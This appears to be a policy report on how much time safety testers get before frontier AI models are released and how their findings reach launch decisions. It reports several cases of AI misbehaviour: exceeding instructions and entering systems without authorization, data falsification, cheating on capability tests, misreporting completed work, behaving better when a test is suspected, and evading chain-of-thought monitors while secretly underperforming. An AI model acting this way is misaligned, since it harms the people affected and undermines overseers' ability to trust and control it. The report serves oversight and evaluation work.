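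Assessments of internal use can also take longer than the interval between releases. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after 15 July, and Anthropic had launched five more models by then.

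### How much models could improve during a review

METR's time horizon measure gives a rough idea of how much AI might improve during a review. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them much faster. The METR paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

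If the doubling time stays the same, the horizon after *t* months is the starting horizon multiplied by 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6). For a 26-month EIS:

- 26 ÷ 3.6 = about 7.2 doublings
- 2^7.2 = a rise of roughly 150-fold

If the latest model could handle an eight-hour task at the notice of intent, its successors would be able to handle tasks of about 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, by the final EIS. By the same formula, the length of task that models can handle would grow by about 9 percent over 14 days, 46 percent over 60 days and 77 percent over 90 days.

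This is an illustration, not a forecast. The long-run figure depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's earlier estimates, from January 2026, were about 131 days for models since 2023 and 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019 (METR, 2026). The table shows how much each estimate would change the result.

| Length of review | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
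|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| 60 days | 46% | 37% | 24% |
| 90 days | 77% | 61% | 37% |
| 26 months | about 150-fold | about 66-fold | about 16-fold |

The choice of estimate makes little difference over two weeks, but over 26 months the fastest estimate gives a rise about nine times as large as the slowest.

Time horizons may also be a poor guide to what models can do in real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR warns that models do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than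 the extrapolations implied. Part of the gap could exist because a company's own projects are harder to score than test tasks, but the comparison is still a good reason not to treat the 150-fold rise as a prediction about useful work.

A model with a 46 percent longer time horizon is also not necessarily 46 percent more dangerous. A small improvement could matter a great deal if it takes a model past a threshold, such as being able to break into a well-defended network.

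The model under review does not change during the study, so findings from a 26-month evaluation of one checkpoint could still be correct at the end, just as a good stream survey remains an accurate record of the year it was done. But by then the company would probably have moved on to other models, and the findings might not apply to them. A long review could avoid this only if the company also held back the later models, or if evaluators kept testing new checkpoints as they appeared. Holding the later models back from internal use would probably also lengthen the doubling time, because AI's help with research is part of the reason it is so short.

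## How long safety testers get before a release

For the 2025 and 2026 models with published testing times, outside safety testers had between three days and four weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic typically released leading models nine or ten weeks apart, so the longest testing period was less than half the time between releases, and several were about a tenth of it.

Companies rarely publish how much time their own evaluators get. Employees can start testing before outsiders do, so they probably get more time. But when a company sends outsiders a near-final model a week before launch, its own staff may not have had that version much longer.

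### Published testing windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects statements about testers' access to models from companies' system cards and evaluators' reports. Anthropic's Claude did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may contain errors. The table gives the main entries since 2025 and adds GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

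Besides METR, the testers include Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI models, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The other two are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The last column is blank where miclchen does not identify the version.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time with the model | Version |
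|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | about a week | |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 4 weeks of access, 3 of work | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | UK AISI | about a week or less | early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | |
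| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | US CAISI | a week | |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | near-final version |

These figures don't show a steady decline, since METR had one week with GPT-4.5 and four weeks with GPT-5 later the same year. The list leaves out models with no published testing time. METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not publish how long that access lasted (METR, 2026). The latest Google model on the list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in early 2024.

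Testers and companies also count time differently. OpenAI reported 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR reported three weeks. Both figures would be right if OpenAI counted only weekdays. As miclchen points out, a tester who gets access seven days before a launch may not spend all seven days evaluating the model.

The company then needs time to act on the results. METR shared its preliminary findings on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. UK AISI began eight days of testing on Opus 4.5 on 13 November, so it finished about four days before Anthropic launched the model. A company can adjust a filter or postpone the launch in that time, but it has little chance of retraining the model and testing it again.

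Some testers have said they ran out of time. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. UK AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks with tools, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

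UK AISI also had to leave an important question about Astra unanswered. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. Astra often considered whether the environment was a simulation, and the result would be much less worrying if it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in one. The institute was still testing this when OpenAI released the model.

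OpenAI's own test with off-limits targets had recorded no attacks by Astra. The two tests differed in many ways, but the difference in their results is a good reason to use outside testers even when they have little time.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published on 11 April 2025, made short testing windows widely known. Its sources were eight people, either OpenAI employees or outside testers, who had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4 had received six months of testing before its release in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless and said the company should have been getting more cautious. Another person, who had tested GPT-4, said some of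 its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating tests. When another reporter asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

The sources were anonymous, but the published testing periods support their account. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5, ending weeks before the story appeared. The figure for GPT-4 is also plausible, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, though it did not say how long each expert had the model. Outside testers had various versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, so testing times did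 not fall sharply right after GPT-4.

The remark about two months is harder to interpret. If testers found a danger in GPT-4 after two months, testers with one week and the same methods would probably have missed it. But a team with better methods might have found it in days, and OpenAI said its methods had improved. Whether better methods make up for the lost time depends on the kind of test.

### Which tests fit in which window

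The times in this table are rough estimates based on the examples below it.

| Test | Time needed | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | hours to days | computing power, then checking the results |
| Long autonomous task | one to several days | the length of each attempt, then expert checks |
| Experts trying to misuse the model | days for a first look, weeks for a thorough one | experts' working hours |
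| Repair and retest | one to several weeks | the repair, then a second round of tests |
| Uplift trial | weeks to months | recruiting people and letting them do the work |

Automated benchmarks can be run in almost any review period. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model tries to improve a smaller AI model, and OpenAI has cut the time limit from ten hours to five. The test covers 12 combinations of models and tasks, which would take 60 hours one after another but five if the company ran them all at once. METR allows at least one to two weeks for a standard evaluation because preparation and checking take additional time.

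Testing a model on long autonomous tasks takes more time because the model has to finish one step before it can start the next. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser without expert guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours, but experts realised that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. The two attempts took 41 hours, excluding the experts' checks, and would have used up more than half of a three-day window.

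Testers can learn something useful by trying to misuse a model for a few days. The US CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of such testing. More thorough testing takes longer. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts and several checkpoints. Experienced teams can start faster, and four private organisations that tested Astra's safeguards already knew OpenAI's policies and systems from earlier launches.

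Uplift trials that involve real laboratory work take longer than any of the windows in the first table. The organisers have to recruit people with little experience, give some of them access to the model, and compare how well the two groups do. Cells and viruses also take time to grow, and faster computers don't speed up their growth. One of the datasets that OpenAI used to test Astra's biological skills came from a 30-day experiment.

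OpenAI therefore did not wait for a new trial. Based on automated tests, outside evaluations and earlier laboratory studies, it treated Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. It said further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. This was a sensible response to an unfinished study, because the lack of evidence led to stronger safeguards instead of weaker ones. But the precaution only determined which safeguards OpenAI used, and the launch went ahead.

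Repairs are the easiest step to leave out of a schedule. If testing takes four days, a repair takes three and retesting takes four, the total is 11 days. A company with a one-week window would have to postpone the launch or release a repair that nobody had fully checked. Before the Astra launch, OpenAI found new ways to get around its safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. The company added protections and said it was continuing to test them against new attacks.

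Some testing mistakes become known only after a model is released. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test wrongly. Similar errors could affect tests for catastrophic risks, which this test did not measure.

### What testers lose with an earlier checkpoint

A company can give testers more time by sending them an earlier checkpoint. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The model can still change after that, so the results may not apply to the released version.

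Testers who saw only an early checkpoint of Astra would have underestimated its ability to control its chain of thought, the reasoning that it and other recent models write out before answering. Automated monitors read this text for signs of misbehaviour, so a model that can control what it writes there is harder to monitor. When OpenAI asked Astra to follow rules about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words, the model succeeded in 60.9 percent of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that this ability grew especially during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

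Early results can still be useful, though more reliable as warnings than as reassurance. If an unfinished model can already write a working cyberattack, the finished one probably can too, unless later training teaches it to refuse. Testers can't conclude much from a failure, because the next month of training might give the model the skill. An early checkpoint may also lack the final filters, in which case testers can't test whether those work.

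Testers can partly address this by repeating their most important tests on the final version, but that also takes time. SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days, an average of four days each if it tested them one after the other.

Testers need to see what a model is doing, even when they have a version close to the final one. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought for only two of its three days of testing. UK AISI relied partly on summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80 percent of these were missing in some long cybersecurity tests.

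### What automation adds to a short window

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times was partly reasonable, because evaluators can now do much more in a day than they could in 2023. In one part of the testing for Astra, OpenAI used AI systems to search for ways around the safeguards. This took an estimated 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. One such chip would have needed nearly 23 years, but about 8,300 could do the work in a day.

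Automation is especially helpful for finding rare behaviour. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data, and it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. If Apollo had been able to run the task only 100 times, the chance of seeing the problem even once would have been:

- 1 − 0.9983^100 = about 16 percent

With 10,000 runs, the chance was almost 100 percent. Apollo could do this in three days because OpenAI let it send the model large numbers of requests at once.

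AI can also help people read the results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. A human would have needed far longer to read the same material.

But faster computers shorten only part of the work. Suppose an evaluation consists of six days of automated runs and four days in which people design the tests and interpret the results. If the runs become ten times as fast, the evaluation takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 days instead of 10. Even if the runs took no time, it would still take four days.

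Interpreting the results is often the difficult part of testing. OpenAI tested whether Astra could pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling the model how many were correct. The company later found in the records that some checkpoints had worked out the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". An automated score alone would have made those checkpoints look better at biology than they were.

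AI models have so far been poor at designing new tests. METR asked models to design evaluations and had its researchers score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of them useful, though METR's own wording was somewhat milder. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators often need the same kind of judgment to decide what a strange test result means.

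Automation has therefore probably made short testing periods more useful for finding dangers that evaluators already know how to test for. It has helped much less with new kinds of danger, such as those that testers apparently needed two months to find in GPT-4.

### Models that are harder to measure

Evaluators also need better tests than they did in 2023. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. One reason is that models become too capable for existing tests. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Longer tasks take more effort to prepare, because a skilled person has to complete each one to measure how long it takes.

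Evaluators can do this work before a new model arrives, so it doesn't have to use up any of the testing window. But they have to keep doing it because time horizons are doubling every few months. OpenAI stopped using two cybersecurity tests because recent models had nearly solved them. Astra then scored 100 percent on one of the replacements, possibly in part because it had memorized old software flaws from its training data. OpenAI built another version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, so it can't have finished that version long before the launch on 3 September.

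METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a test can fail even when evaluators have the right version of the model. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its usual software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
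|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Another week with the same tasks might not have helped much, because METR needed tasks on which the model could not cheat.

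Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. At a high reasoning setting, 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples from Astra mentioned that the model was being evaluated, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Because of this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was safe.

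More runs can't correct the error that arises when a model behaves better because it suspects a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 95 percent of evaluation runs. Evaluators would measure a rate of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 percent. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise but no closer to 2 percent.

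More realistic tests may help. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra would have continued them. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence of improvement than results from a test the model can easily recognize, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

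In Apollo's data task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 0.17 percent of runs. In June, METR had found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. It warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's improvement could mean that it learned to do this, or that OpenAI made it more honest.

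The coding simulation supports the more hopeful explanation, but OpenAI's tests of deliberate underperformance are less comforting. When the company told Astra to answer questions badly and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of the cases. The same monitor caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the test measured its ability to underperform secretly rather than its tendency to do so. But OpenAI acknowledged that it probably could not reliably detect secret underperformance if the model attempted it.

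More time would help with some of these problems. UK AISI could have finished its experiments on whether Astra attacked only when it knew that the targets were simulated, and Apollo could have built tests that the model was less likely to recognize. But METR argues that no ordinary pre-release evaluation can establish whether training has taught a model to evade monitors, because this requires deep access to the company's internal systems. The company's own evaluators are in a better position to investigate because they can see when a model's behaviour changes during training, which an outsider with only one checkpoint cannot do.

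## What happens to a safety objection close to launch

An employee who notices a worrying change in a model still has to persuade someone to act on it. The finding has to go through a committee and senior executives, and it may reach them after colleagues have set a launch date.

### The route from tester to board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on models that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

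Evaluators put their test results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, staff describe the planned protections and any known limitations in a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether the protections are enough.

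| Who | Role in the launch decision |
|---|---|
| Evaluators | Report the results and their limitations |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends launching, testing further or adding safeguards |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects the recommendation |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees the leadership's decisions |
| Any employee | Can request a summary of the results and report a suspected breach of the policy |

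The framework's main text sets no minimum number of days for any of these steps. It gives evaluators no formal appeal if the group or the leadership rejects a finding. It provides for investigating reported breaches, but not for holding the launch in the meantime. The group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation, but the leadership can refuse. The framework calls for the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which favours adding a filter over postponing a launch.

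An evaluator has the most power when a finding concerns one of the framework's thresholds. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them. Such a finding can delay a model until the safeguards are ready, although the company decides when they are good enough. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

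OpenAI has a much faster rule for stopping work during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated monitors that look for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Unanswered questions about a launch instead go to executives, who may decide to go ahead.

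There is a similar check before internal use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was evaluated for misaligned behaviour, and the result could block employees from using the model. A check at this stage lets evaluators influence the decision before the model has access to the company's own systems.

Anthropic's account of how findings on Fable 5 reached its Responsible Scaling Officer gives no minimum times either.

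The rules can also change while evaluators are working under them. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's policy in September 2025, and the company updated it in April 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment.

The route also depends on having people to write the reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

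### How a launch date weakens an objection

Staff who find a problem have to reproduce it, repair the model or its safeguards, and test the result. If there isn't enough time to do this before the launch, somebody has to ask for a delay, and a delay hurts the company more once it has announced a date or promised the model to customers.

Suppose this work takes 12 days and each day of delay costs the company $1 million. Executives estimate that launching with the problem would cost $10 million on average, including emergency repairs and lost customers. An announcement doubles the daily cost of delay. If nobody has reproduced the finding, the executives give it only a 50 percent chance of being real, which halves the expected cost of ignoring it.

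| Situation | Days left | Delay needed | Cost of delay | Expected cost of launching anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early finding | 20 | none | $0 | $10 million |
| Late finding | 5 | 7 days | $7 million | $10 million |
| Late finding after an announcement | 5 | 7 days | $14 million | $10 million |
| Late finding that nobody has reproduced | 5 | 7 days | $7 million | $5 million |

Executives who only compared these costs would postpone the launch for an ordinary late finding, but they would go ahead despite the same flaw if the company had already announced the date or if nobody had reproduced the result. They would postpone in all three cases if the flaw threatened $100 million in losses, and in none if it threatened $100,000. Lack of time therefore matters most for findings that are serious but not overwhelming.

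Competition can make delay even riskier for a company. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. An evaluator who asks for another week at such a time is also asking executives to risk falling behind a rival.

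### GPT-4o and the launch party

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Press reports that year said the safety team's testing took about a week. The company reportedly sent launch party invitations before the team had run its tests, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. An unnamed source said, "We basically failed at the process."

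There were more than 100 outside testers, according to OpenAI's answers to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and they had various versions of the model for much longer. Both accounts can be true, because the safety team may have had to wait for a nearly final version.

Although a company can cancel a party at little cost, the invitations matter because they suggest that managers already expected the tests to support the launch, much as the federal whale agency had promised to support the Makah hunt before studying it. The reports suggest that testers had little time to find a dangerous result, or to be heard if they found one. They do not identify such a result that executives ignored.

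### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

In August 2026, evaluators at OpenAI raised a concern about GPT-6 Astra several weeks before its launch. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its safety testing and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

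OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, partly because of the Astra finding and partly because one of its research models had attacked Hugging Face. It used the pause to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold afterwards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards two days later, 27 days after the first public warning.

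OpenAI made the opposite decision next, confirming on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the launch had been days or weeks away and that researchers had raised the safety concerns during internal testing.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it did not always tell users accurately what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to go beyond its instructions, proceeding without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

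The second problem was hard to separate from one of the model's strengths. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks. According to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. A fix that made the model ask permission more often could also have made it give up too easily, so staff would have had to retest both its safety and its usefulness.

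News reports disagreed about whether this was a delay or a cancellation. Beaumont called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Zeff added that the company would work on the safety of future models instead. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, between five and nine weeks after the decision. That interval is how long customers waited for a successor, not a delay in releasing GPT-6.1.

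OpenAI had separately paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition is more useful to an analyst than a two-week pause because work restarts when there is enough evidence instead of when time runs out, although the company still judges the evidence.

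On the same day as the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing the rules for this requirement, which would let a finding stop a model before the company had a product to announce.

### Time, severity and the cost of saying no

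A comparison of OpenAI's decisions suggests that more time does not always make an objection more effective. In July 2025, the company had also postponed an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that the launch had been set for the following week when chief executive Sam Altman said the team needed more time for safety tests.

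| Model | Concern before launch | Time left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | no specific finding reported | little | launched |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | high-risk areas needed more testing | about a week | postponed with no new date |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | possible critical cyber capabilities | 27 days | launched with more safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | more deception and unauthorized action | days or weeks | not released |

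The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 probably had less time than those who worried about GPT-6, yet their objection had a greater effect. Severity does not fully explain this either, because the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems is at least as alarming as a moderate increase in deception. However, a company can partly control misuse by blocking dangerous requests, while it can't easily filter out a model's tendency to mislead users about completed work.

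GPT-6.1 was also relatively easy for OpenAI to give up, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and OpenAI already had a leading product. Researchers could also easily compare GPT-6.1 with its predecessor, which let them show that the new model had become worse without first agreeing on an absolute standard for deception.

Executives had other reasons to listen. Reports of misbehaving AI agents had attracted wide attention, Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and industry leaders were due to meet President Trump the next day. Outsiders cannot know whether the same objection would have succeeded in a quieter month. The cases suggest that reviewers need time to produce evidence, but that the decision then depends heavily on what the company would lose by acting on it.

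Outside experts welcomed the decision but wanted to know more about how OpenAI had reached it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but argued that a private company should not be responsible for such a choice.

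### Staged and limited launches

Companies can avoid some of these conflicts by releasing a model gradually. They can start with trusted customers, watch how those customers use it, and restrict or withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI's framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to recommend different launch conditions and lists access limits as a possible safeguard. In the worked example, a company that had already announced its date might still give the model to a few selected customers while staff finished the repair.

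A limited launch also gives evaluators evidence that they can't get in a laboratory. Real users try things that testers did not think of, and a company that has seen a problem in use can fix it sooner. For a harm that appears quickly, affects few people and is easy to undo, a limited launch may be better than another month of artificial tests.

The argument for gradual deployment is weaker when a model differs greatly from earlier ones. Trager said in Fortune (2025) that this approach works best when a company releases models often and makes only minor changes each time. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always meet that condition. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, warned in the same article that a gradual rollout may expose the public to harmful behaviour before the company has fully dealt with it.

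GPT-6 Astra illustrates Trager's concern. The Stack reported that Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, described it as a very significant jump in capabilities but also "an important decrease in monitorability". A staged launch only protects people if the company can see what is going wrong at each stage, but OpenAI planned to leave only days between releasing the model to the first selected organisations and to all paying subscribers.

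Each stage also has to last long enough to reveal rare harms. Suppose a model causes serious harm once in every million sessions. If 100 selected organisations each ran 1,000 sessions a day for three days, they would have only about a 26 percent chance of seeing the harm even once in those 300,000 sessions. If the company then released the model to the public and people ran ten million sessions a day, it could expect about ten serious cases on the first day.

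Some launches can't be reversed. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't take back their copies. Aidan Clark, then OpenAI's head of research for the delayed open model, gave this as a reason for holding the model to a high standard: "This one can't be deprecated." Even a company that can withdraw a model from its own servers can't recover stolen data or undo a cyberattack.

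### When employees doubt that a model can ever be released

The most limited launch keeps a model inside the company. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

Her sources said the strongest unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The most advanced had also shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing a misleading version of it for monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

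The sources are anonymous, and the report is not a survey, so it can't show what proportion of employees hold these views. But the objection it describes would take more than another week of testing to resolve. If nobody knows how to make a model controllable, a longer review before launch can confirm the problem without solving it. Researchers would need time to develop new methods, and the company would have to decide whether to keep using or training such models in the meantime.

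Keeping the model internal also leaves much of the danger in place, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills, adding that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson pointed to a recent delay in pretraining to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

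Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that the executives would put profits ahead of safety. A policy of using models only inside the company could make it harder for these employees to object, because the company would have no public launch to postpone and might publish less about the model's risks. Their objections would have to reach the people who decide whether to start the next training run, or how much access the current model gets to the company's systems.

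## Rules and schedules that would give AI reviewers more time

Safety reviews that companies schedule around a public launch do little to check models they use only internally, and launch dates leave most testers with days or weeks. Some rules and proposals from 2026 would make a company wait a fixed time before it uses or releases a new model. Others would have analysts report at regular intervals, or test a model throughout its training, whether or not a launch is near.

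### Government access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that led officials to design a voluntary scheme for examining the most capable AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Officials had until 1 August to produce the details.

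The 30 days are a maximum, so like NEPA's two-year limit, they don't guarantee reviewers any minimum amount of time. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and the government's testers then get no time.

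The government influenced one launch more than five weeks before the scheme was due. In late June 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. The request came from conversations with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. OpenAI made the model generally available in July.

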